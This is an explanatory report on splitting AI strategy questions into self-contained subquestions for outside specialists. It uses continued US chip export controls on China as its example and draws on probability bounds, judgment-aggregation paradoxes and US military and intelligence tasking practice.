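# Splitting AI Strategy Questions into Parts That Outsiders Can Answer

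## What does it mean to split a strategic question for people who lack the full picture?

A strategic question is about what an actor should do or what the overall situation is, and its answer depends on many uncertain facts and on values. Governments, companies and research institutes face a growing number of these questions about artificial intelligence, such as whether to restrict chip sales, how soon AI systems will automate research, and how far to cooperate with a competitor. Very few people know enough to answer such a question well in one go. One remedy is to split it, which means replacing it with narrower questions that specialists can answer and then combining their answers.

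The coordinator divides the strategic question into narrower subquestions, hands them out and combines the answers. The coordinator could be a minister's staff, a research manager or a piece of software. An outsider is a person or AI agent who answers a subquestion without seeing the full picture. A subquestion is self-contained if someone can answer it correctly without knowing the strategic question.

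A coordinator splits the question into parts, outsiders answer the parts, and the coordinator combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Much of the literature calls the splitting "decomposition" or "factoring", and the last step is known as recombination. A proper split produces both a list of subquestions and a rule for combining the answers, and people tend to leave the rule vague. That does no harm if the rule is to add up the numbers, but for questions about AI strategy the rule is almost never that simple.

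### Five more years of chip controls

The rest of this report uses the example of whether a government that leads in AI chips should keep export controls on a rival for five more years.

The United States and China are the obvious case. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, but the policy has changed direction several times. Washington tightened the rules in 2023, then announced in December 2025 that it would allow sales of the H200, a strong but older chip from the American company Nvidia. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. On November 16, 2026 the government tightened the rules again. Exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries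 now need a licence, and China may no longer rent large quantities of the chips it is barred from buying. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expects Congress to write limits on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. Eighteen months is less than a third of the five years in the example.

A first attempt at a split might give these subquestions:

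- How many advanced AI chips does the rival make?
- How many more does it get from smugglers?
- How much does a shortage of computing power slow its AI research?
- How would it respond to five more years of controls?
- How much risk should the leading country accept?

They look alike as a list, but a coordinator can't treat them alike.

How many chips the rival makes is close to an ideal self-contained question, because an analyst could answer it without having heard of export controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce about 1.5 million of them in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so Epoch AI also converts both totals into "H100-equivalents", a unit equal to the on-paper computing performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022. That gives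 880,000 for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore about a quarter of Nvidia's in chips but less than 4% in computing power. Both figures are right, and the coordinator will get one or the other depending on how they word the question, but the outsider can't know which one they need.

The word "makes" can also mislead. By Epoch AI's breakdown, roughly 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips rely on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or will get from smugglers. That third matters a lot to someone deciding about export controls, because the controls threaten it.

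Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia from satellite images they bought. They used the type, size and number of the cooling units to estimate that the computers inside could draw 286 megawatts across four buildings. They then looked for signs of operation, such as water vapour above a cooling tower and the blur of moving fans, and concluded that three of the four buildings were running. Using Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips would fill the racks, they arrived at about 113,000 chips, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

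That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Each step in the chain is a small, self-contained question, and the person who measures cooling towers doesn't need an opinion on trade policy. One site can't establish a national total. Horinger is also only a partial check on Epoch AI's sales figures, because the mix of chips comes from those figures.

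How many chips were smuggled into China through the end of 2025 is also a factual question, but the people who know are hiding the answer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of all the computing power in China, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The analysts used two methods. On the export side, they added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then scaled this up to account for undetected cases, allowing for a detection rate anywhere from 10% to 80% because they do not know the true rate. On the Chinese side, they multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the volume each one sells. The export method gave a median of about 530,000 and the resale method about 700,000.

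Officials have not been able to narrow the range by asking directly. Senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on December 3, 2026, and McGuire writes that Huang "could not, or would not" supply the number.

Estimating past smuggling is also a different kind of question from forecasting future smuggling. Epoch AI attributes part of the rise between 2024 and 2025 to tighter controls, which made smuggling more profitable. Forecasters looking at the next five years therefore have to know which controls to assume, so their question isn't self-contained.

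The effect of scarce computing power on research depends on definitions that the question leaves open. RAND's May 2025 commentary *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in capability within 2025, while the United States kept far more chips, and better ones. The slowdown might look negligible if it is measured by the test scores of the best model, but it could look severe if it is measured by how many experiments a laboratory can run at once or how many customers it can serve. "Less computing power" is also ambiguous. Epoch AI's smuggling figures, for example, leave out the chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Someone has to choose between these meanings before any specialist can start, and choosing well requires knowing why the coordinator is asking.

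The rival's response depends on what else the leading country does. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, describes China's ability to acquire restricted chips as "sustained and adaptive". China also has other ways to adapt, such as using domestic chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), the AI company DeepSeek intends to build a cluster that would use half as many chips as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce of that model this year. An expert on Chinese industrial policy who was asked only "how would China respond to five more years of controls?" would first need to know whether the controls cover just chips or also the machines that make them, and whether the ban on renting is included.

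Measurements can't determine how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree on every figure above and still disagree about whether slowing a rival is worth the lost sales and the chance of a worse relationship. Leaving this judgment until last is risky. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, complains that analysts fixate on each new development in export controls without first asking what the real stakes are.

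The same answer to one subquestion can support opposite recommendations once it is combined with answers to the others. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes from production figures to the conclusion that controls should stay. It estimates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's output by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's, and that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But a reader with different views on the other subquestions could use the same figures to argue for selling more, since with a gap that large, some sales might do little harm and earn a lot. The choice between these conclusions depends on how much the extra chips would speed up Chinese research, what Beijing would do without them, and how much risk one is willing to run, which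 are the three parts that are hardest to give to outsiders.

### Why anyone asks outsiders

Ideally, one very well-informed person would think through the whole question. The most basic reason to split it is that few such people exist, and they are busy with other work.

People may also lack specialist knowledge. Hardly anyone who can weigh the diplomatic consequences of an export ban can also estimate a building's power use by looking at its roof. C4ADS traced restricted chips by combining Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate data. Working with such records is a profession of its own.

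Coordinators also want answers that are independent of each other and of the coordinator's own opinion. Someone who firmly supports controls may unintentionally lean towards the smuggling estimate that suits their case, while an outsider who doesn't know whether a high estimate strengthens or weakens that case has no reason to lean either way. When several outsiders separately reach similar answers, their agreement is evidence that the answers are right.

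The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI and Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated the cumulative total, and all three estimates roughly agree. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers and the volume per seller, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Customs records are a better cross-check because they don't depend on anyone's guess about the number of sellers. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

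Outsiders may also lack the full picture because of secrecy. A government that is thinking of dropping its controls may not want contractors, markets or the rival to know, and it may hold facts that it can't share. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk hopes that the US government already has a credible secret estimate and offers its own in case there is none. ChinaTalk can't tell whether the people making the decision need its answer.

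These reasons don't show that splitting works. Splitting a question preserves its answer only under fairly demanding conditions, and experiments in which each person sees one fragment of a problem have had mixed results.

### Flynn's case for untangling first

In September 2017 Carrick Flynn, who handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, published a post called *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*. He argued that most of the many talented people who wanted to work on AI strategy could not yet be of much use.

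The main questions in AI strategy were entangled and under-defined. Flynn's list included whether one actor or several would end up with advanced AI, how arms races work and how to dampen them, and how open researchers should be. A lawyer or an economist can't simply take one of these questions and answer it, because it is unclear what would count as an answer and each question leads into the others. Somebody first has to do what Flynn called disentanglement research. The EA Forum, where Flynn's post appeared, keeps Flynn's definition in its entry *Disentanglement research*, which describes work in areas "where the core concepts, questions, and methodologies are under-defined."

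In Flynn's argument, disentangling produces tractable questions, specialists study them, and their findings give strategic direction. Only then should people push for particular policies. Acting earlier is dangerous because policies are hard to reverse, and Flynn wrote that it is much easier to start an arms race than to stop one. Even a little progress on disentangling would be hugely valuable, since each disentangled question could create work for dozens or hundreds of others. In the terms used here, Flynn thought that outsiders were plentiful and the coordinator's first step was the bottleneck.

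Flynn also thought the skill was rare and hard to spot in advance. Flynn had tried such research and failed, and could recognise good work only once it was finished. The best advice on offer was to read around, find a topic and "do magic", which does not explain how to do the research. A colleague, Jade Leung, suggested some concrete products, including a future scenario broken into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every possibility.

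The post is now headed "No longer endorsed", so it is evidence of how a well-placed person saw the field in 2017, not of Flynn's present view. Even then, some reviewers of the draft disputed how central this kind of research was.

The sharpest objection came from a commenter with experience of the medical establishment. AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, and the commenter suggested that people learn how such complex organisations work from the bottom up, by dealing with them. If ten clever people with no medical background tried to divide the medical establishment into neat, exhaustive hypotheses, the commenter wrote, they would "hallucinate some nonsense" that someone with years in the field could refute in minutes. The commenter recommended working with or inside the institutions instead, even on less important issues.

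The chip example gives the commenter a good deal of support, because it depends on facts that one learns from customs officers and compliance lawyers. Someone dividing the question in the abstract would probably assume that China buys American chips whenever it is allowed to. But after the United States lifted its restrictions in July 2025 on the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, China restricted imports of it. The same person would probably also miss the gap that McGuire describes, which let companies sell AI chips without a licence to the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker because the rules did not cover Chinese firms located in the United States.

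The order of events also doesn't fit Flynn's chain well. Washington imposed controls before it had a clear strategic picture, and several of the most useful subquestions exist only because it did. For example, nobody could count smuggled chips before there was a ban. Another commenter on the post had suggested something similar, that it might be better to start, watch what happens and adjust.

Flynn's argument holds up best for the subquestion about slower research. Even someone with years of experience inside a ministry can't say how much a shortage of computing power "slows AI research" while one analyst means lower test scores and another means fewer experiments. Somebody has to separate those meanings before it is worth sending the question to anyone.

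## When can a question be split without losing the answer?

Separating the meanings of "slows AI research" gives specialists something to work on, but their answers may still not add up to an answer about export controls. Three conditions must hold for them to add up. Each subquestion must be self-contained. The answers, as outsiders report them, must include everything the coordinator needs, including how they depend on one another. And the coordinator must know before the answers arrive how to combine them.

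Pricing a shopping list meets all three conditions. Three people can each price a third of the list without knowing who is coming to dinner, the price of the fish doesn't depend on the price of the bread, and everyone knows to add the prices to get the total. Questions about AI policy almost never split this cleanly, so it helps to know how wrong the answer can get when a condition holds only roughly.

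### Parts that barely affect each other

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave a general account of systems that people can study in pieces. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact weakly but not negligibly. Over a short period, each part behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, each part depends on the others only through their overall state.

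His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. The walls between rooms are well but not perfectly insulated, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the cubicles within a room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature. Someone can therefore study a single room for an afternoon and ignore the rest, and after that, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the building. Splitting the building by room works because heat moves slowly between rooms. Observers who each took a few cubicles from every room would learn much less from the same number of thermometers.

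The chip example looks nearly decomposable over three months. The rival's factories and the smugglers' routes already exist, and neither changes much in response to the other. Over five years they affect each other a good deal, because Huawei relies partly on smuggled memory and a shortage of domestic chips makes smuggling more profitable. A panel on smuggling would then need to know roughly how many chips the rival makes each year, but not the details of each factory.

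Simon conceded that very few of all conceivable systems have this property, but he thought it was common in nature and society. The price of a commodity, for example, depends mostly on a few other prices and some economy-wide totals. He noted that consumer spending is an exception, because it has strong links to almost every part of the economy. The strictness of the controls is a similar exception in the chip question, because it affects domestic production, smuggling, the renting of chips abroad and Beijing's response. A coordinator therefore has to assume a level of strictness and tell every panel what it is, rather than leave it to one panel.

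Simon himself also suggested that the world may seem easy to divide because people fail to notice or understand the systems that don't divide. He pointed out that an outline can show how its main headings relate to each other and how the details within each heading relate, but not how a detail under one heading relates to a detail under another, so people tend to lose those links. Huawei's reliance on smuggled memory is one such link. It belongs partly under home production and partly under smuggling, so a panel on either could reasonably leave it to the other.

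It also matters whether each part can be checked on its own. Simon described a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the same person would need about five hundred. The dials are equally separate in both cases, but the clicks let the person confirm each setting before finding the others. An estimate of last year's chip production can be checked in a similar way when better records appear, but nothing similar will confirm how much risk a country should accept.

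### Two panels that each say 0.6

Suppose that five more years of controls succeed only if the rival's home production stays low (A) and smuggling stays low (B). The coordinator has set a numerical threshold for "low" in each case and will keep the controls if the chance of success is at least 0.5. One panel of outsiders estimates the probability of A at 0.6, and another estimates the probability of B at 0.6.

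Multiplying the two gives 0.36, well short of the threshold. But multiplying is correct only if A and B are independent, meaning that learning that home production stayed low would not change anyone's estimate for smuggling. The coordinator didn't ask either panel about that.

Suppose home production stays low in sixty of a hundred equally likely futures, and smuggling also stays low in sixty. If these are the same sixty futures, the chance of success is 0.6. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, they still share twenty futures, because there are only a hundred in total, and the chance of success is 0.2. The panels' answers are therefore compatible with any chance of success from 0.2 to 0.6.

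If smuggling has a 0.9 chance of staying low when home production stays low, the chance of success is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, and the coordinator should keep the controls. If that conditional chance is 0.4, the chance of success is 0.24, and the coordinator should drop them. Both panels' answers could be correct in either case, so they aren't enough to settle the decision.

Both cases are plausible. Strict enforcement would stop both smuggled chips and the smuggled memory Huawei needs, so A and B would tend to happen together. But Chinese companies that can't buy enough domestic chips will pay more for smuggled ones, so low domestic production could make heavy smuggling more likely.

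The simplest remedy is to also ask how likely smuggling is to stay low if home production stays low. The coordinator only needs to know whether the answer is above about 0.83, which is 0.5 divided by 0.6. The answer would probably change the coordinator's belief about the whole more than a slightly better estimate of either 0.6 would. The outsiders still don't need to know about the policy decision, but they do need to know something about home production.

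Another remedy is to find a shared cause and ask about each of its states. Suppose that enforcement is equally likely to be strict or lax, and that A and B each have a 0.9 chance under strict enforcement and a 0.3 chance under lax enforcement. Each panel's overall answer is still 0.6. If nothing else connects A and B, the chance of both is 0.81 under strict enforcement and 0.09 under lax enforcement, which averages to 0.45. Multiplying the overall answers would have given 0.36.

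The limits of 0.2 and 0.6 come from a general rule. For n requirements with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all of them hold satisfies

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all hold) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

Mathematicians call these the Boole–Fréchet bounds. Salako's *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) describes them as sharp, meaning that nobody can narrow them without learning more than the separate probabilities. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) proves the same limits for conditional statements such as "smuggling stays low if the controls continue", the kind these panels are estimating.

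The range widens quickly as the coordinator adds requirements. These are the results when every requirement has a probability of 0.8:

| Requirements | Lowest possible | If independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

With five requirements, each one fails in twenty of the hundred futures. If no two ever fail together, the failures cover all hundred futures and the plan never succeeds. If all five fail in the same twenty futures, the plan succeeds in the other eighty. So even if all five 80 percent estimates are correct, the plan's chance of success could be anywhere from zero to 80 percent. This problem is separate from the errors people make when they multiply long chains of probabilities.

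Checking the requirements in pairs helps a lot but doesn't settle the matter. Suppose the coordinator asks about all ten pairs and finds that every pair is independent. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) derives the range of probabilities that remains, which for five requirements at 0.8 each is 0.16 to 0.40. The figure of 0.33 is correct only if there are also no connections among three or more requirements.

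Engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) call the idea that analysts can ignore dependence one of their field's "pernicious myths" in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for the US government's Sandia National Laboratories. A fire, a flood or a manufacturing fault can disable several supposedly independent safety devices at once, and such common causes often matter more than random breakdowns.

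The separate probabilities are usually easier to defend than any claim about how they are related. Iskandar (2026) makes this point in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* about fields from public health to engineering, where data on each input may be limited and data on how inputs vary together even more limited. Analysts often assume independence without examining it. In Iskandar's worked example, ignoring or simplifying dependence gave a narrower range of outcomes than the evidence justified. Iskandar recommends keeping what is known about each input, allowing every form of dependence consistent with it, and reporting the whole resulting range.

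Some ways of recombining the answers avoid most of the trouble. If the coordinator wants the expected number of advanced chips that the rival will obtain, they can add the expected number made at home to the expected number smuggled, regardless of how the two are related. They need to know how the two are related only to estimate how far the total might stray from that figure. Adding also keeps information that is lost when each number is labeled only "low" or "not low". A rival that makes slightly more chips than the limit and smuggles none would fail the test of A and B, even though it might have less computing power than a rival that stays just under both limits.

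### Majorities that do not overlap

A coordinator can run into similar trouble when most of the outsiders agree on every part. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes an example from courts that Kornhauser and Sager had earlier named the doctrinal paradox. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, which requires that there was a valid contract and that the defendant broke it.

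| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the judges vote on each issue, two find a valid contract and two find a breach, so the defendant loses. If they vote on the case as a whole, the defendant wins two to one. Each judge has reasoned correctly from their own views, and the outcome depends only on how the court counts the votes.

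This can happen because the bounds allow as few as one third of the judges to accept both premises when two thirds accept each, and exactly one third do here. With three premises, the share who accept all of them can be zero. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do it if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Two of the three say yes to each question, but all three oppose the purchase because each says no to a different question.

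A court can at least notice the conflict, because each judge has a view on the whole case. A coordinator who asks one panel about home production and another about smuggling learns the majority view on each question but nobody's view on the combination. The coordinator has chosen to count by premises, perhaps without realising there was a choice, and can't detect a conflict from the answers.

Better voting rules don't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can accept any mixture of consistent individual views, give every member equal weight and treat every proposition in the same way, while also guaranteeing that the group's views are complete, are consistent and include everything that follows from them. A group therefore has to give up at least one of these requirements. It can rely on its members' views lining up along a single scale from left to right, in which case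 majority voting is safe. It can give one person the final say. Or it can vote on certain propositions first and accept whatever follows from them, which is what a coordinator does when splitting a question. List and Pettit warn that people won't always agree about which propositions to put first.

Their theorem concerns yes-or-no judgments. Asking for probabilities reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Suppose three advisers all think A and B are independent. The first gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second 0.1 and 0.9, and the third 0.9 and 0.9. Multiplying the average probability of A by the average probability of B gives 0.40, but averaging the advisers' own estimates that both will happen gives 0.33.

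In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz studied which way of counting gets closer to the truth, using the example of a university department that should give a candidate tenure only if the candidate is good enough at both teaching and research. In their model, an odd number of voters judge each quality, every voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and their errors are independent.

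Voting on the premises is always better than voting on the conclusion if the aim is to reach the right conclusion for the right reasons. If three voters are each right about each quality 60% of the time, premise voting gets both qualities right 42% of the time. Conclusion voting is right for the right reasons only when most voters are right about both qualities, which happens 30% of the time. If each voter's accuracy is between 50% and about 71%, premise voting becomes almost certain to be right for the right reasons as the group grows, while conclusion voting becomes almost certain not to be. Each voter has less than an even chance of getting both qualities right, so adding voters makes it less likely that most of them will.

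The two methods are closer if the reasons don't matter. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that premise voting is still better in most cases, but that conclusion voting can be better when there are few voters, they aren't very accurate and each premise is unlikely to be true. With the same three voters and premises that are each true half the time, conclusion voting reaches the right answer 73% of the time in the model and premise voting 71%. If the voters are right 80% of the time, premise voting is slightly better, at 90% to 89%.

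Conclusion voting does well in the first case because a voter's mistakes about the premises can cancel out. A voter who wrongly rejects a candidate's teaching and wrongly accepts their research still correctly votes against a candidate who teaches well but is weak at research. This exception is relevant to AI policy, where small panels with modest accuracy are common. But the model also assumes that the premises are independent, and in the chip example they probably aren't.

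How finely the coordinator splits the question can also change the result. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that premise voting can give one answer on broad premises and the opposite answer on narrower ones. Suppose one adviser thinks smugglers will mainly use Malaysia, another thinks they will mainly use Singapore, and a third expects little smuggling by either route. Two of the three advisers reject each route, so a coordinator who asks about the routes separately concludes that smuggling will stay low. If the coordinator instead asks whether smuggling will be heavy by at least one route, a majority says yes.

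### Why the rule has to come first

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that neither way of counting votes is always better. They want judges who face the paradox to hold an open "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing matters such as whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. This is better than letting habit decide, but judges who already know everyone's views also know which verdict each method will produce, and that probably sometimes influences their choice. A coordinator who picks a rule after seeing the answers has the same problem, and may have no colleagues to object.

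Setting the rule early also shows which questions are worth asking. The 0.5 threshold in the chip example depends on how bad it would be to drop controls that would have worked, compared with keeping controls that fail. If dropping them wrongly would be a disaster, the coordinator might keep them even at a 0.15 chance of success. The panels' two answers would then be enough, since the chance can't be below 0.2. They would also be enough for a coordinator who insisted on 0.7, since the chance can't be above 0.6. Only a coordinator whose threshold is between 0.2 and 0.6 needs to ask how smuggling depends on home production.

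### Which questions meet the conditions

Questions about quantities can usually be split without losing the answer. One example is Huawei's output, once the coordinator has said whether to count chips or computing power. Later evidence can show whether an estimate was right, and the coordinator can often combine estimates by adding them.

Questions about historical base rates also work well. A historian can count how often countries under a technology embargo built their own substitute within five years, and nothing the coordinator decides now will change those cases. The coordinator still has to specify which embargoes are similar enough to include. Base rates can also solve the dependence problem. Instead of asking separately how often home production stayed low and how often smuggling did, the coordinator can ask how often both stayed low together. The historian would then count the overlap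 directly, though there may be too few cases for a reliable figure.

Checkable technical claims are suitable to split off, for similar reasons. Whether a particular machine can make a particular chip doesn't depend on anyone's trade policy, and a second engineer can test the answer.

Questions about how other actors will respond can't be split off cleanly, for two reasons. Beijing's response depends on the whole package of controls, as the chip example showed, and it will in turn change China's domestic production and smuggling. Asking experts to forecast the response to a specific package helps up to a point, but if the package has five features that the government can each include or leave out, there are 32 possible packages, and few experts would have the patience to forecast Beijing's response to all of them.

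Someone has to choose the concepts, including what "slowing research" means, before splitting the question, because that choice determines what the other outsiders should measure.

Splitting questions about values fails for a different reason, which Kornhauser and Sager illustrate with three friends choosing a restaurant. Patricia cares about the food and thinks the bistro's is better. Lisa also cares about the food but prefers the ribs place. Jane thinks the ribs place has better food but wants to go to the bistro because it is nearer. If the friends vote first on what matters, they choose food, and when they then vote on which restaurant has better food, they choose ribs. Yet two of the three want to go to the bistro, and Kornhauser and Sager think they should simply go there. People can be mistaken about a contract, but they have the final say over their own preferences, so a group has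 little reason to split those preferences into parts. A coordinator who asks people which aim of export controls matters most, and then which policy best serves that aim, could end up with a policy that most of them oppose.

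## How do intelligence services turn a policymaker's question into separate tasks?

Armies and spy agencies were splitting questions long before anyone tried it on AI strategy, and some of their instructions are public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Intelligence Series* calls Joint Publication 2-0, which covers intelligence work from planning and collection through to analysis and feedback, the "keystone document" for all the American services. The U.S. Army's *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (2014) is more useful here because it explains step by step how to split a question. It is a manual for the staff officers who decide what scouts, drones and eavesdroppers should look for.

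### From a commander's question to a drone flight

The Army's procedure starts from a decision a commander expects to make, such as where to send patrols next month. The commander picks the few questions about the enemy, the terrain or the local population that matter most to the decision. The Army calls these priority intelligence requirements, and commanders keep the list short because drones and scouts are scarce. Each question has a deadline, the last moment an answer could still affect the decision. Staff officers plan backwards from the deadline, allowing time to collect, analyse and deliver the information.

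In the manual's counterinsurgency example, the question is "What threat cells are conducting attacks that destabilize the AO [area of operations]?" Drone photographs can't answer that, so the intelligence staff break it into narrower questions, such as where the cells' leaders and technicians are operating in villages X, Y and Z, and who is sheltering them.

Analysts then list indicators, which are observable signs that point towards or away from an answer. The manual's examples include strangers who suddenly appear in an area, more foot and road traffic, and rented houses that nobody lives in. The absence of an expected sign can also be an indicator.

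Indicators are still too vague to hand to a collector, as *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) points out. The staff therefore turn each indicator into specific information requirements, each tied to a place and a time. They then match each requirement to a sensor or a person who can answer it, and the operations officer orders the collection.

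The table follows the manual's example to the end, with an invented last question and task, and then does the same for chip controls.

| Step | Insurgents | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Where to send patrols | Whether to keep the controls |
| Priority requirement | Which cells are behind the attacks? | Is the rival building up computing power without American chips? |
| Indicator | Houses that people rent but don't live in | New data centers running on the rival's own chips |
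| Specific requirement | Does anyone carry boxes into these three houses after dark this week? | How many cooling units at this site are running this month? |
| Task | A drone with a night camera watches the houses | A satellite company photographs the site |

Cottier and Bye's study of the Huawei campus at Horinger in effect did what the last two rows of the right-hand column describe. They thought of counting cooling units because they knew what they wanted to estimate.

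Under the manual, the staff also plan how one answer should change the next task. A brigade might ask an informant about a road the day before a drone is due to fly over it. The staff can then send the drone elsewhere if the informant reports nothing, or launch it early if the informant reports a lot of activity. They also try to assign different kinds of collectors to the same target, since an enemy who can fool a camera may not also be able to fool a radio intercept. A coordinator who sends out every subquestion at once and waits for the replies gets neither benefit.

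### How much the collector knows

A drone crew can count boxes without knowing why the count matters. Analysts usually don't share their indicators with collectors, so the crew may never hear that empty rented houses suggest an insurgent cell. Even so, each Army requirement should state who needs the result and when, what to look for, where, and why. Collectors can also send a task back. If the staff ask a unit to intercept a radio signal that its equipment can't receive, the unit reports this and the staff revise the task or ask another headquarters for help.

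In practice, analysts and collection specialists often don't talk enough. Cline and colleagues, drawing on reports from Army training exercises, complain that headquarters tend to give the whole job of writing requirements to one section, which may not know what each sensor can detect. The results include duplicated work, unfocused collection and questions that nobody updates as the enemy moves. Cline and colleagues want analysts to write the priority requirements and the indicators, specialists in each kind of collection to write the specific requirements, and collection managers to keep the two groups in contact. So people who split questions professionally have concluded that those who know how to measure something should help word the question.

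The manual gives much less guidance on combining the answers than on splitting up the question. It notes that indicators "usually do not stand alone" and leaves analysts to combine them into patterns. An unoccupied rented house might hold weapons, smuggled cigarettes, or nothing because the tenant is abroad. The manual has no rule for how many such signs should change the commander's mind, so analysts must use their judgment.

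### Colby's 69 questions

An army commander can order everyone in this chain to act, but national intelligence agencies answer to different bosses. The US government has 18 intelligence organisations, nine of them in the Defense Department (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

William Colby tried to make all the US intelligence agencies work from one list of questions. When he became Director of Central Intelligence in 1973, he took charge of the CIA and of coordinating the other agencies, though he controlled only the CIA's budget. In the CIA's *Key Intelligence Questions for FY 1974*, he explained that a short list of questions would be the main near-term guide to collection and analysis, and that how well each agency answered them would influence later spending. The list for fiscal year 1975 had 69 questions. Colby's senior specialists met with the agencies to plan how to answer each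 one, the agencies promised specific work, and Colby assessed the results at the end of the year.

The Senate Select Committee that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976 had trouble finding many activities that had changed. The plans came out nine months after Colby's questions and mostly listed work already under way. The Defense Department drew up more than 1,000 key questions of its own. Its Defense Intelligence Agency wrote its requests to collectors much as before, then worked out which of Colby's questions each request could be said to serve.

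Only 7% of the reports from American military attachés, or 2,111 reports, dealt with any of Colby's 69 questions, and together they covered just 34. The agency objected, reasonably, that attachés have access only to certain kinds of information. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, was the exception. About 70% of its requirements related to the list, and the committee thought the NSA had made a serious effort.

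The year-end assessment couldn't show much either. Colby's specialists relied on the collectors' own accounts of what they had done, and each agency calculated its costs differently, so nobody could compare the figures. According to the CIA's history of its directors, Colby had also hoped that the policymakers would meet to discuss the questions, but the chairman was too busy, so Colby had to ask for written comments. The last assessment appeared in the autumn of 1976, after Colby had left, with a warning not to base spending decisions on it.

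The committee blamed Colby's lack of authority over money, and its evidence supports that. Timing mattered too. The CIA's clandestine service argued that recruiting an agent takes so long that it couldn't answer a question about a near-term gap unless it already had someone in place. A list that changed every year therefore couldn't do much to steer recruiting that took longer than a year.

The modern successor to Colby's system is the National Intelligence Priorities Framework. *ICD 204* (2007), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), describes its three parts: a set of topics approved by the president, a process for ranking countries and groups under each topic, and a matrix of the resulting priorities, updated twice a year. Under the 2021 revision, ODNI's *National Intelligence Priorities Framework*, the president and the national security adviser choose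 the top tier of priorities, and agencies put common codes on their collection requirements so that officials can track who is working on what.

The director now has more authority than Colby had, and can approve requirements and settle conflicts over tasks, with exceptions for the president and the defense secretary. Secrecy News' *A New Policy on Setting Intelligence Priorities* (2021) describes the framework as perhaps the most important administrative tool for managing American intelligence.

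Outsiders have a harder time telling whether it changes what agencies do, because the yearly evaluation goes to the president. Agencies can use the same trick as in 1975 and put a code on work they would have done anyway. A matrix also ranks subjects, so a collector who saw a high number beside "Chinese semiconductors" would know that the subject matters but not what finding would change anyone's decision, which is where the Army's procedure starts.

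### Puzzles and mysteries

About a third of Colby's questions were about the motives behind Soviet foreign policy or about Soviet military technology. An engineer can learn a lot about a missile from a good photograph, but motives are a different kind of subject. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the US National Intelligence Council, described the difference in *Risks and Riddles* (2007) as one between puzzles and mysteries.

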